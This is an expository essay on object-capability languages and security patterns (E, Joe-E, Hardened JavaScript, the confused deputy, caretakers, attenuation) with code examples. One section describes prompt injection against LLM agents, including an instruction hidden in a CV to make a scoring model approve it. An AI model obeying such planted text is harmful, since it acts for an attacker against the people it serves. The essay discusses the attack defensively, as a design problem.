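# Object-capability languages, from E and Caja to secure JavaScript, and what AI agents can borrow from them

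## How a reference can serve as a permission

In an object-capability language, code can affect the world outside itself only through the references it holds. A reference is a value that lets one part of a program reach another, such as an open file, a window or a database connection. In most languages, code that lacks a reference can usually fetch what it needs by name from a library that every program shares. Object-capability languages don't allow this, so code can use a file only if it has a reference to it, and a programmer decides what a component may do by choosing which references to pass to it. Programmers call such a reference an object capability. Nobody can forge it, and it both names an object and grants the right to use it. "Capability" here means a permission that one program can hand to another, rather than what a system is able to do.

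The idea matters most where people run code they did not write and do not fully trust. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on the object-capability language E, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs processor time, some memory, a window to draw in, the user's clicks and a file for the score. On the mainstream systems Miller surveyed, it runs with all the user's permissions, so it could delete their files, read their email or send spam from their machine. An attacker who exploits a bug in Solitaire could do the same. Running the game as an applet, with almost no permissions, makes it safe but leaves it unable to save a score. Some sandboxes let the user list a program's permissions in advance, but the permissions it needs change while it runs.

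The principle of least authority (POLA) recommends that each component get only the authority its task needs. According to Miller, how much authority a task needs depends on how one program tells another which thing to work on, a design choice that few people would connect with security.

### Two ways of copying a file

Miller compares two Unix commands that do the same job:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
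cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` copies the contents of foo.txt into bar.txt. The user types it at a shell, the program that reads commands and starts other programs, and the shell passes `cp` the strings "foo.txt" and "bar.txt". These strings carry no rights, so `cp` has to ask the operating system to open the files, and the operating system checks whether the user who started `cp` may read the first and write the second. Because the user might type any pair of names, `cp` must run with the right to open every file that the user can open. As long as files are passed by name, this is the least authority `cp` can work with, so an administrator can't reduce it.

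In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the symbols `<` and `>` make the shell open the files itself. It opens one channel for reading foo.txt and another for writing bar.txt, then starts `cat` with both attached. `cat` copies the input channel to the output channel and never receives either file name. Unix calls such a channel a file descriptor, a small number that points into a table the operating system keeps separately for each running program. A program can use its numbers but cannot edit the table, so it cannot make up a descriptor for a third file. The least authority `cat` needs is the right to read foo.txt and write bar.txt.

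On an ordinary Unix system, this difference doesn't limit what either program can do, because both run with all of the user's rights. A malicious `cat` could ignore its descriptors and open other files by name. In their 2003 paper *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use the same two commands and observe that object-capability systems differ from Unix mainly by removing the `cp` style, since Unix already has the `cat` style. Programming languages are a natural place to do this because a program that calls a function looks up the names of the arguments in its own scope, and the function receives the objects themselves, much as `cat` receives open files.

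The strings given to `cp` designate the files, that is, they indicate which files are meant, but the right to open those files comes from the user's account. A file descriptor both designates a file and carries the right to use it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the kind of authority that `cp` draws on ambient authority, defined as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for the right people. A Unix program presents no credential when it asks to open a file, and the request succeeds or fails according to who started the program.

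Ordinary users might not notice if ambient authority went away. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) gives the example of a word processor. Today, when someone picks a document in the "Open File" dialog, the operating system gives the word processor the file's path name, and the word processor is free to ask for any other file. The operating system could instead open the chosen file and pass the word processor the open file. The user would make the same clicks, but the word processor could damage only that document and could not encrypt the others or send anything over the network. The essay contrasts this with confirmation prompts, which people soon learn to approve by reflex. The example leaves out the fonts, settings and list of recent documents that a real word processor also opens, and someone has to grant access to those too.

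### The confused deputy

Solitaire shows the danger of a program with more authority than it needs. Ambient authority also causes trouble in programs that were given their authority for a good reason. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, was stored in a directory named SYSX. The operators gave it a licence to write files there so that it could record statistics about the use of language features in a file called STAT. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. Customers could name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence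 for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

Many retellings, including the one in Habitat Chronicles, say the compiler was supposed to write the billing records. In Hardy's own account, it had no reason to access BILL. The damage came from a licence that let the compiler write to the whole directory because it needed to write one other file there.

Hardy finds each of the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler cannot refuse output files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to use them. It cannot refuse SYSX, because some people have legitimate access there, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. A check for BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed and would need an update whenever someone added another. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state whether it was acting under its own licence or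 its customer's rights, but some applications soon needed more than two such "hats", and the company had other kinds of authority besides access to files. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file had grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its operators and its customer, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Such a program is a confused deputy. In the capability version, the operators give the compiler a capability to STAT when they install it, and the customer passes in a capability to the output file. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A customer without access to BILL has no capability to it to pass in, so the attack fails before the compiler starts, without any check on file names. Hardy adds that the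 capability systems his group later built were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, but he is reporting on his own work and gives no measurements.

### Permission, authority and access lists

Hardy's customer had no direct access to BILL and damaged it anyway, which is why Miller separates permission from authority. Permission is direct access to an object, while authority includes every effect a user or program can cause, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose Alice and Bob are two programs. Alice may write to /etc/passwd, the Unix file of user accounts. Bob may not, but he can send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob sends her, Bob has authority to write the file without permission to do so. If Alice's code accepts only changes to Bob's own entry, his authority shrinks to that entry, even though no permissions have changed.

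Someone checking that a system is safe can easily list who has direct access at the moment, but the list would miss Bob. Calculating authority exactly is intractable, because it depends on everything that every program might do. Miller recommends calculating an upper bound instead, which takes account of how some well-understood objects (such as Alice) behave without trying to predict the behaviour of everything else. Such a bound sometimes rejects a safe arrangement, but it never approves an unsafe one. Miller also points out that nobody can be sure whether Saltzer and Schroeder's "principle of least privilege", formulated in 1975, meant least permission or least authority.

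Mainstream operating systems record permissions in access control lists, which store with each file the users who may read or write it. A capability system stores with each program the references it holds. One table of programs against resources can represent both arrangements, with access lists as columns and capabilities as rows, so many people in computer security came to regard them as equivalent. Miller and colleagues object that the table is a snapshot and omits the rules by which it changes. An access list has to name its subjects, which pushes designers towards a small, stable set of them, usually user accounts. A reference can go to a component that was just created and will soon be gone. With an access list, a program also needs a separate name to ask for the resource, which brings back the gap that Hardy's customer exploited.

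Gutmann (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, objected to *Capability Myths Demolished* on a cryptography mailing list, arguing that an author can demolish any myth by picking examples carefully and offering solutions that need not work in practice. The objection is partly fair as a comment on adoption, since every mainstream operating system still relied on access lists in 2017, according to Habitat Chronicles. But it doesn't answer the point about designation, which Hardy drew from a system in commercial use. How well capability languages have worked in practice is a separate question, and their record includes some serious failures.

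### From operating systems to JavaScript

Capabilities began in operating systems. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965) set out the basic operations for a machine that runs many programs at once, and gave each computation a list of capabilities to the objects it could use. The paper appeared in a journal in 1966, the year most later authors cite. In 1974 David Redell described how to make access revocable by placing a forwarding object, now known as a caretaker, in front of the real one. Hardy and his colleagues built KeyKOS, an operating system in which programs reach even directories through capabilities.

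Programming language researchers reached the same idea by a different route. In the Actors model, which Carl Hewitt and colleagues published in 1973, computation consists entirely of messages, and the model's "locality laws" are close to the connectivity rules that E enforces. In the same year, James Morris pointed out that an experimental language called Gedanken already behaved much like Dennis and Van Horn's system. Joule, a 1990s language, drew on Actors and was a direct precursor of E. E appeared in 1997 at Electric Communities, a company that was building a shared virtual world across machines whose owners had no reason to trust one another. The company wanted users to extend this world with their own code, but held the feature back until it could offer it safely. According to Miller, the company failed before it could do so, but E survived as open source.

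To use E, programmers had to learn a new language. Caja, which Google released in 2008, instead translated untrusted JavaScript into a form that obeyed object-capability rules. Hardened JavaScript, its present-day successor, is meant to achieve the same result within the standard language.

### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. In each round, it sends the model a task and a list of available operations, carries out the operations requested in the model's output, and adds the results to the text for the next round. Each request is a tool call, such as one to send an email with a given recipient and body. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that an attacker wrote to redirect the agent's actions.

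In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". He gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it. Programmers know how to prevent SQL injection, in which data typed into a web form runs as a database command, because a database can keep commands apart from data. A model has only a sequence of text to continue. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, and he advises designers to focus on non-LLM safeguards that limit what the surrounding system can do. Where a system makes tool calls based on a model's output, he tells them to assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to the tools could do.

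An object-capability programmer would recognise this advice as least authority. They would want to replace the general power to send email with a tool handle, a reference or token that lets the agent make one narrow kind of tool call, such as a reply to one particular correspondent. It is less clear that the rest of the theory applies. Hardy's repair worked because the compiler's code fixed which capability each write used, and no customer could change that code. In an agent with several handles, the model chooses among them, and injected text can influence the choice. The runtime of a language like E also keeps references separate from data, so a program that passes on text does not ordinarily pass on access. E does have an exception, the off-line capability, which can take the form of a web-style address. Whoever receives that string can obtain a reference from it, and programs on separate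 machines use it to make first contact. This exception becomes the normal case when a handle appears in a model's text, because the model may copy the handle into an outgoing message like any other string. Miller and colleagues concede that Boebert's well-known 1984 argument against capabilities holds for systems that cannot distinguish transferring a capability from transferring data, although some designers have found ways around it. Can a narrow tool handle still serve as an object reference, and if only in part, which guarantees remain?

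## The rules of an object-capability language, and how E enforces them

Whether a tool handle can stand in for an object reference depends on what makes object references safe to rely on. Miller explains this with a simplified model that fits E, several other languages, and operating systems in the tradition of Dennis and Van Horn. An ordinary program works if its language lets it do its job, but the security of an object-capability program also depends on what the language stops other code from doing. The model's central rules therefore cover how an object can get a reference.

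### Objects, references and devices

Most objects in the model are instances, which combine code with state. The state is a table of the references the instance holds, and the code determines how it reacts to a message. While reacting, an instance can use the references in its state and any that came with the message. It affects other objects only by sending them messages, which can also carry references.

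The remaining objects are primitives. Some are devices, which connect the program to the outside world, so code can write to a disk or draw on a screen only by sending a message to a device it holds a reference to. Others are loaders, which turn program text into running instances. The rest are data, such as the number 7, which give information but no access. Any code that can work out a number can have it, and Miller notes that this includes private keys. The model therefore does not limit who can guess or compute a secret string, which matters wherever a string works as a permission. He uses "capability" only for references to things other than data.

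### Four ways to obtain a reference

Suppose Bob and Carol are two objects. How can Bob come to hold a reference to Carol? Assigning to variables doesn't help, because it only moves or discards references that Bob already has. That leaves the creation of objects and the sending of messages, and the possibilities depend on which of the two objects existed first. Miller arrives at four:

- Initial conditions: Bob already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
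- Parenthood: Bob exists, Carol does not, and Bob creates Carol. At that moment, Bob holds the only reference to Carol.
- Endowment: Carol exists and Bob does not. Alice, an object with a reference to Carol, creates Bob and puts that reference into Bob's initial state.
- Introduction: Bob and Carol both exist, and Alice holds references to both. Alice sends Bob a message that contains the reference to Carol.

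In E, an introduction looks like `bob.foo(carol)`, where `bob` and `carol` are variables in Alice's code. Return values follow the same rule, because the model treats a call as two messages. The caller creates a small object to receive the answer and sends it along with the request, and the answer comes back as a message to that object.

Miller concludes that "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose a program consists of two groups of objects, and no object in either group holds a reference to an object in the other. When an object creates a new one, the new object starts with references from its creator's group, and at first only its creator can refer to it, so it joins that group. Only an object that already refers to both groups could introduce an object in one to an object in the other, and no such object exists. The groups stay separate however long the program runs and whatever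 their code does. Garbage collectors, which free the memory of objects that a program can no longer reach, rely on the same reasoning.

If a single object holds references into both groups, the groups can interact only in ways that its code allows. Someone who wants to know what one group can do to the other can concentrate on that object.

### What the language must forbid

Most object languages already come close to these rules. Miller writes that to follow them fully, a language has to prohibit a few abilities that object-oriented programming doesn't need: forging pointers, directly accessing another object's private state, and keeping mutable static state.

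A C++ program can turn an integer into a pointer, so code that guesses an address gains a reference that nobody gave it. Similarly, if Alice can read Bob's private variables, she can copy a reference out of them without Bob's code ever sending it. A static variable belongs to a class, not to any one object, and typically any code that can name the class can use it. If Bob stores a reference in a static variable, Carol can read it there even though neither object ever held a reference to the other. C++ breaks the object-capability rules because of its pointers, while Java and Smalltalk break them because programs can change their static variables.

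### Objects in E

In E, every value is an object, including numbers, and code uses an object only by sending it messages. This E program counts visitors at two entrances:

```
def makeVisitCounter() {
    var visits := 0
    def counter {
        to record() { return visits += 1 }
    }
    return counter
}

def lobby := makeVisitCounter()
def garage := makeVisitCounter()
lobby.record()     # 1
lobby.record()     # 2
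garage.record()    # 1
```

Each call to `makeVisitCounter` creates a new variable, `visits`, and a new object that can use it. Such an object is called a closure, meaning a piece of code together with the variables around its definition. The keyword `to` defines a method, a kind of message the object responds to. The function serves the same purpose as a class in Java, and each counter has its own count.

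The connectivity rules prevent anyone from resetting the lobby's count. E keeps a changeable variable in a small object called a Slot. Calling the function creates the Slot and then creates the counter with a reference to it, which is a case of endowment. The counter's only method returns a number, not the Slot, so no other object can obtain a reference to the Slot. The program contains no access check, and a reader can confirm from the first seven lines that the count is safe.

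Several parts of a program may share one counter, and some of them may be hostile. A simple Java version gives wrong answers if the count exceeds the largest number its integer type can hold, or if two threads call it at once, so it is correct only if all its clients behave well. Miller wants objects to meet a higher standard, which he calls defensive consistency. A defensively consistent object never gives incorrect service to well-behaved clients, whatever its other clients do, although hostile clients may be able to stop it from giving any service. E and its libraries aim for this standard. Addition in E, for example, either returns the correct sum or visibly fails.

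E doesn't offer the same guarantee that a service will keep running. Basic operations in E use memory, so one object can exhaust the memory that the others need. It can also loop forever. E groups objects into process-like units called vats, and Miller regards the vat as the smallest unit for which resource limits are practical. A hostile object can therefore halt everything in its vat, but it can't make the lobby counter report a wrong number. Miller argues that this is often good enough, because an attacker tends to gain more from corrupting a system than from stopping it, and because people notice when a system stops. He considers E unsuitable for systems that must keep going even if that means some inconsistency.

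### Loading new code

A running program can add new code through a loader. The loader takes the new code's text and a table that supplies a reference for each name the text uses but doesn't define, and it returns a new object. A loader has the property of loader isolation if this table is the new object's only source of references and the loader's caller receives the only reference to the new object. Alice can then run code that Alice's programmer does not understand and would not rely on. The programmer denies the code access to something by leaving it out of the table.

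To make the requirement exact, Miller imagines a slow loader that interprets the text step by step, using only the text, the table and the incoming message. Real loaders hand the code to something faster, such as the processor, but the code must not be able to do anything it couldn't do under the slow loader.

A loader breaks isolation if it honours magic names, which are names in the program text that it connects to authority missing from the table. Unix has this problem because its `exec` call, which starts a program, cannot withhold the system calls, including the one that opens files by name. Programs on Hardy's KeyKOS also made system calls, but these only let a program use capabilities it already held.

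Magic names also explain why Java falls short, and they do so better than static variables. If each Java class is treated as an object, its static variables are part of that object's state, which the model allows. A Java programmer can write a class loader that decides what each imported name refers to, and so controls which classes the new code reaches. But the class loader cannot override certain system class names, and some of those classes give access to the outside world. Miller doesn't blame Java's designers, who were not trying to build an object-capability language, and he is impressed by how close they came. E's own loader has a minor flaw of the same kind. It recognises a few names, such as `true` and `throw`, even when they are not in the table. None of them gives any authority, so he calls the flaw "mostly harmless", but he thinks it needs fixing.

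### Confining a program from an untrusted seller

In 1973, Butler Lampson described the confinement problem of how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it will not pass the data on. Miller compares this to buying a pocket calculator, before wireless, from a manufacturer one doesn't trust. The calculator might get sums wrong, but the buyer could see that no wires came out of it and could safely type in financial data. Miller's solution checks a program's references in the same way that the buyer checked for wires.

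Max sells a calculator program and wants to keep its code secret. Cassie wants to use it without giving Max her figures. Both rely on a pair of objects that come with the platform. One is a function that makes factories, and the other is a guard that checks whether an object is one of those factories. Leaving out the stamp that the guard looks for, the function amounts to this:

```
def makeFactory(program :Data) {
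    def factory {
        to new(grants) { return loader.load(program, grants) }
    }
    return factory
}
```

The sale then goes as follows:

1. Max calls `makeFactory` with the text of his calculator. The marker `:Data` makes E reject the argument unless it is pure data, so Max can't hide a reference in it.
2. The function returns a factory that bears a stamp no other code can apply. Max sends this factory to Cassie.
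3. Cassie's code runs the guard on the factory and accepts it only if the stamp is there.
4. Cassie calls `new` with a table of the references she wants the calculator to have.
5. The loader creates the calculator and returns the only reference to it to Cassie.

Because of loader isolation, Cassie knows that she supplied every reference the calculator started with, and Max holds no reference to it. She can make several calculators, and they can't communicate unless she connects them. Max's code also stays secret, because the factory has no method that returns it. If he had offered Cassie a calculator that was already running, she could not have known what else it was connected to.

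The factories in KeyKOS were more flexible. Max could give a factory some of his own capabilities, called "holes", to pass on to each calculator, and Cassie's check would succeed only if she approved of them. KeyKOS also had read-only capabilities, which let a program observe changes but not cause any. With these, Max could update the calculator's algorithm while Cassie remained certain that nothing flowed back to him.

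Confinement covers only overt channels, the ones provided by the platform's rules. A calculator might still signal to another program by deliberately varying its speed while the other program times it. Miller excludes these covert channels because he is analysing a model, and they come from the machine that runs it. Confinement also requires a platform that both sides are willing to rely on. Max will want his code to go only to a machine that will keep it secret, and Cassie needs one that will isolate the calculator. If no machine satisfies both, they cannot use the method. Cassie can't solve this with cryptography, because she can't use it to find out what a program on a distant machine is connected to.

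### The claim that capabilities cannot confine

Many researchers thought that capability systems could not do any of this. In 1988, Paul Karger wrote that they had a "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". In 1997, Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten argued in a widely cited paper on Java security that any two programs able to exchange references could share their capabilities without the system intervening, so every program with a capability had to be trustworthy. In 2001, Chander, Dean and Mitchell still claimed that nothing limits how far access rights spread in a capability system.

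Miller and colleagues call this the Confinement Myth, and their reply follows from the rule of introduction. Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice has access to both of them. Someone who distrusts Bob can keep Alice from getting a reference to him, and then the objects on Alice's side can't reach him, even by cooperating. Wallach and his co-authors were right that programs need a way to exchange references, but they overlooked that it can be withheld. Karger had himself acknowledged that KeyKOS achieved confinement with factories, and noted that this sometimes took two calls and returns where another system needed one.

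Boebert's 1984 argument poses a harder problem, because here the two programs do have a connection. A military rule lets a program with secret clearance send information to one with top-secret clearance, but forbids the reverse. If the channel between them can carry capabilities, the lower program can send up a reference that the higher one uses to send information back down. Miller has Cassie build the channel from a single variable, giving the lower program only a function that writes to it and the higher program only a function that reads it. She also declares that the variable holds integers, so E rejects any attempt to store a reference in it. The lower program could still encode the text of an off-line capability as an integer, but the higher program would need an object that turns such text into a reference, and Cassie need not provide one.

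Miller and Shapiro trace the supposed proofs of impossibility to analyses that considered only which objects have access to which. Cassie's channel fails such an analysis because it can receive a reference from below and is connected to the program above. One has to read its few lines of code to see that it never passes a reference on.

*Capability Myths Demolished* did not persuade everyone. Miller (2003) told a mailing list of Squeak programmers, in *Notice of New Thread*, that the USENIX Security conference had rejected it. In 2015, Jerry Leichter, who contributed to the same cryptography list where Gutmann had criticised the paper, praised it but complained that Miller and colleagues answered objections by bringing in extensions to the capability model. This complaint is weak on confinement, because Dennis and Van Horn's design already required Alice to have access to both Bob and Carol,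 and Miller says that programmers could easily have built his constructions on it. But the critics were right about some systems called capability systems, such as Cal-TSS, which lacked this requirement.

### Joe-E: the same rules inside Java

In *Joe-E*, Mettler, Wagner and Close describe a subset of Java that follows the object-capability rules. Every Joe-E program is also a Java program with the same meaning, so programmers can keep their compiler and most of their habits. A verifier checks each source file separately and reports violations much as a compiler reports errors, without changing the code.

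| What the verifier rejects | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Native methods, which bypass Java's safety rules | Code could break into any object |
| Static fields that can change or lead to something that can | Objects could exchange references without holding references to each other |
| Exceptions with changeable contents | A reference could escape inside an error report |
| Custom `finalize` methods, which run when Java discards an object | An attacker could get hold of an object that its constructor had refused to build |
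| `finally` blocks and code that catches Java's serious errors | An attacker could exploit an object that had stopped halfway through a change |
| Library methods outside an approved list | Code could open files by name or read private fields |

The rule about exceptions prevents a leak that is hard to spot in the code. Suppose Alice calls Bob, and Bob calls Chuck, passing a reference that Alice should not have. If Chuck throws an exception containing the reference and Bob doesn't catch it, the exception reaches Alice. An attacker can also exploit serious errors by using up nearly all the memory just before calling a target, then catching the resulting error while the target is in an inconsistent state.

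Much of the difficulty comes from the Java library, which gives all code a great deal of ambient authority. Choosing which parts are safe to expose is called taming. Java's `File` constructor turns any path name into access to that file, so Joe-E excludes it. Joe-E also excludes `getParentFile`, because code with access to one file could use it to reach the top of the file system. Another constructor opens a named file within a given directory, but it accepts any path on the machine if no directory is given. Joe-E replaces it with a wrapper that first checks for a directory. Mettler and colleagues consider taming a substantial weakness of their approach, because a single mistaken approval could undo the guarantees. A security review of an earlier project had found that E's own list wrongly allowed several methods.

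In return, reviewers can check some security properties by reading a small part of a program. One example is a class that keeps a log in a private field and has one public method, which appends a line. In Joe-E, a reviewer can tell from this class alone that no other code can change or delete an entry. In ordinary Java, the reviewer would have to read the whole application, because code elsewhere could access the private field through reflection, Java's facility for inspecting programs as they run.

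Java's type system also helps, since a method's signature limits what a caller can pass to it. Mettler and colleagues describe an image-decoding plugin that takes and returns an array of bytes and cannot keep any state between calls. The plugin may decode an image wrongly, but it can't open a network connection or carry information from one image to the next. Joe-E does not limit the plugin's use of memory or processor time, so the plugin could also hang the program.

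An open-source HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines was converted to Joe-E so that its output depends only on its input and it has no side effects. A larger example is Waterken, a server that runs web applications from mutually distrustful parties within a single Java process. It consists of about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of unrestricted Java, and the Java part needs the same careful review as any other Java program.

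The Waterken server saves an application's data after each request, and must save either all the changes or none. If it saved a payment's arrival in one account but not its departure from the other, a customer could create money. Because Joe-E applications cannot keep changeable data in static fields or reach files on their own, the server can find every change by following references from the objects that the request used. Reviewers can therefore check the storage code without reading the applications.

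Mettler and colleagues built these projects themselves, and they neither counted vulnerabilities nor compared Joe-E with plain Java. Their experience shows that people who know capability design well can build a substantial server this way, but it is little evidence of how other programmers would do. They expect that most would need training. Where training everyone is impractical, they suggest that an expert divide the system into modules with narrow interfaces. Less specialised programmers could then write the modules that no longer affect security, and their code would only have to pass the verifier.

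## Attenuation: passing on less authority than one holds

The connectivity rules determine who can get a reference to an object, but whoever has one can send the object every message it accepts, for as long as they keep the reference. A programmer who wants to grant less authority creates another object that can do less, and passes on a reference to that one instead. Object-capability programmers call this attenuation. It needs no new language feature, because the weaker object is ordinary code that holds a reference to the stronger one.

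### One log, a writer and a reader

In his 2026 lecture *Designing “least-authority” JavaScript apps*, the computer scientist Tom Van Cutsem develops the main patterns from one small example. An application keeps a log of messages and loads two modules, one by Alice that should only add messages and one by Bob that should only read them. The application's developer has no reason to trust either module. Many JavaScript programmers are in this position. In 2018, npm, the registry for shared JavaScript code, estimated that its packages supply 97% of the code in a modern web application.

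```js
class Log {
  constructor() { this.entries = []; }
  write(text) { this.entries.push(text); }
  read() { return this.entries; }
}

const log = new Log();
alice.setup(log);
bob.setup(log);
```

The class describes an object with a list, `entries`, and two methods. `push` adds an item to the end of the list. The application calls each module's `setup` function with the log as its argument, and Bob's code can now do much more than read:

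```js
log.write("false entry");   // adds a message
log.read().length = 0;      // deletes every message
log.write = () => {};       // makes later writes do nothing
```

Bob's code can add a message because it holds the whole log. It can delete every message because `read` returns the log's own list, and setting that list's length to zero empties it. It can also replace the `write` method, after which Alice's messages vanish without an error. In the lecture, Bob's code also tampers with JavaScript's built-in objects and reads a file of passwords. Hardened JavaScript prevents both by isolating each module, and the repairs below assume this isolation.

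The simplest repair is for `read` to return a copy:

```js
read() { return [...this.entries]; }
```

The three dots copy the messages into a new list, so Bob's code can empty that list without affecting the log. This is not enough while Bob's code still holds the whole log. The class doesn't hide its list, and `log.entries.length = 0` would delete the messages directly. Van Cutsem's next step is to give each module a single function:

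```js
const write = harden((msg) => log.write(msg));
const read = harden(() => log.read());
alice.setup(write);
bob.setup(read);
```

Bob's module now has a function that calls `log.read`, but it can't use this function to reach the log itself, because callers can't access the variables that a function uses. `harden`, which Hardened JavaScript supplies, makes an object unchangeable, along with everything that other code could reach through its properties. The function needs hardening because JavaScript functions are objects, with properties that other code could alter. Hardening the log itself, as an intermediate version in the lecture does, would be a mistake, because it would also freeze the list in `entries`, and Alice's module could no longer add to it.

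With single functions, whoever uses the log has to remember to split it up. They also have to change every `setup` call when the modules need something more, such as the number of messages. Van Cutsem therefore has the log's own code do the splitting:

```js
function makeLog() {
  const entries = [];
  const size = () => entries.length;
  const reader = { size, read: () => [...entries] };
  const writer = { size, write: (text) => { entries.push(text); } };
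  return harden({ reader, writer });
}

const { reader, writer } = makeLog();
alice.setup(writer);
bob.setup(reader);
```

The list is now a local variable, so `harden` does not freeze it and no module can reach it. `reader` and `writer` are facets, meaning objects that share state but expose different operations on it. The one-way channel Cassie built between two programs was also a pair of facets.

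Unlike Cassie's channel, which accepted only integers, this log accepts any value, and `read` copies the list but not the items in it. Alice's module could therefore log a function. If Bob's module called it, Bob could send information or references back to Alice, although he was supposed only to read. Checking that each message is text would prevent this.

### Taking access back

Suppose Bob's module should be able to read the log only until a support case closes. David Redell's caretaker, from 1974, makes this possible. Miller gives a slightly simplified version in E, which translates into JavaScript as follows for the log's reader:

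```js
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  function check() {
    if (!enabled) throw new Error("disabled");
  }
  const caretaker = {
    read() { check(); return target.read(); },
    size() { check(); return target.size(); }
  };
  const gate = {
    enable() { enabled = true; },
    disable() { enabled = false; }
  };
  return harden({ caretaker, gate });
}

const { caretaker, gate } = makeCaretaker(reader);
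bob.setup(caretaker);
```

The application keeps the gate and gives Bob's module the caretaker. When Bob's code calls `caretaker.read()`, the function `check` does nothing because `enabled` is true. The caretaker then calls `reader.read()`, which copies the list, and returns the copy to Bob's code.

When the case closes, the application calls `gate.disable()`, which sets `enabled` to false. If Bob's code calls the caretaker again, `check` throws an error and the call never reaches the log. Bob's module still has its reference to the caretaker, but the reference is now useless to him and to anyone he shared it with, because he only ever had the caretaker to share. Bob does keep any messages he has already copied.

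Miller's original works for any object, because E lets a programmer write a single method that forwards every message, whatever its name. Van Cutsem's version for the log is shorter. It has no flag, and revocation erases the caretaker's reference to the log, so the application can't restore access later.

A caretaker protects the log only if the log's methods never return the log itself or its internal state. The original `read` returned the internal list, so Bob's code could have called it once, kept the list, and seen new messages arrive in it after the gate closed. Many JavaScript programmers also end methods with `return this`, which returns the object itself, so that they can chain calls. A caretaker that passes on this return value gives the caller the object it was meant to guard. Miller's solution is the membrane, a wrapper that also wraps everything passing through it.

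Revocation is also less certain across a network. If the log is on another machine, the application's author can run the caretaker on their own machine, where they can always switch it off, but all of Bob's calls must then pass through that machine. Running the caretaker next to the log avoids the detour, but a network failure could then stop the `disable` message from arriving, and Bob would keep his access. Miller suggests a gate that disables itself after losing contact with its owner for a set time. The owner can enable it again after the network recovers.

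### Why critics said that capabilities are irrevocable

Several researchers have claimed that none of this is possible. In 2001, Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote that in systems where capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". The reasoning seems sound at first, because once Bob's module holds a capability, nobody else can remove it, and the capability alone grants access.

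*Capability Myths Demolished* accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, because the capability that Bob's module holds leads to the caretaker. As with confinement, Miller and Shapiro trace the error to analyses that count only permissions. By that measure, Bob never had permission to access the log, so there was none to revoke, and he still has permission to use the caretaker. He lost his authority over the log because the caretaker's behaviour changed, and a list of permissions doesn't describe behaviour. Miller and Shapiro add that, as far as they know, nobody who made the claim pointed out a flaw in Redell's design.

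In an object-capability system, every object can hold references to others, which is all a caretaker needs to make access revocable. The mistaken belief that capabilities can't be revoked is easier to understand if one pictures them as keys. A door can't hold the key to another door, so a revocable door can't be placed in front of a permanent one. In *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026), a mailing list exchange, Karp says that any capability system can use caretakers, including those whose capabilities are random strings.

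The critics still have a point, because revoking a capability takes advance planning. The owner of a file with an access list can remove Bob's name at any time. A capability programmer who might want to revoke access has to put the caretaker in place before handing over the reference, because if Bob's module receives the reader directly, the programmer can't withdraw it later. Each caretaker also adds a step to every call, although KeyKOS and its successor EROS reduced this overhead by storing where a chain of forwarders led.

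Caretakers also make auditing harder. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with permission to access an object, so that after an incident they could see who might have been involved. For the log's reader, that list would include the caretaker but not Bob, who can read every message. Miller and Shapiro point out that this can happen without anyone misbehaving. The list would be misleading here because the application's author followed good practice and gave Bob less authority.

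An auditor could instead follow every chain of references and assume the worst about each object. This would catch Bob, but the auditor would also conclude that he might obtain the reader itself, which the caretaker exists to prevent. To get the right answer, the auditor has to find the caretakers and read their code. This is feasible if they are few, short and written in a standard way, but much harder if every programmer invents their own.

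### Limits on amount

A forwarder can apply other conditions besides an on/off switch. Miller calls forwarders that let only certain messages through filtering forwarders. Alice's module is a good candidate for one, because it could fill the computer's memory by writing without end. This forwarder gives it a budget of characters:

```js
function limitWriter(writer, budget) {
  let left = budget;
  function write(msg) {
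    if (typeof msg !== "string") throw new Error("text only");
    if (msg.length > left) throw new Error("over budget");
    left -= msg.length;
    writer.write(msg);
  }
  return harden({ write });
}

alice.setup(limitWriter(writer, 1000));
```

If Alice's code writes a message of 600 characters, 400 remain. Another message of 600 then causes an error, while one of 400 succeeds and uses up the rest. A spending cap works the same way, with money in place of characters.

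The check for text stops Alice's module from logging functions, and the budget depends on it too. Without it, Alice's code could pass an object whose `length` is NaN, the value JavaScript uses for "not a number". NaN is neither greater nor less than any number, so the object would pass the budget check. The subtraction would then set `left` to NaN, and every later message would pass too. A spending cap would also have to refuse negative amounts, because subtracting one raises the balance.

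Even this version lets Alice's module add millions of empty messages, which don't count toward the existing limit but still take up space in the list. Preventing this requires a separate limit on the number of messages. Object-capability rules guarantee that Alice's module can reach the log only through this forwarder, but they don't guarantee that the forwarder does what its author intended. Someone has to design each narrow interface and think of the inputs that would break it.

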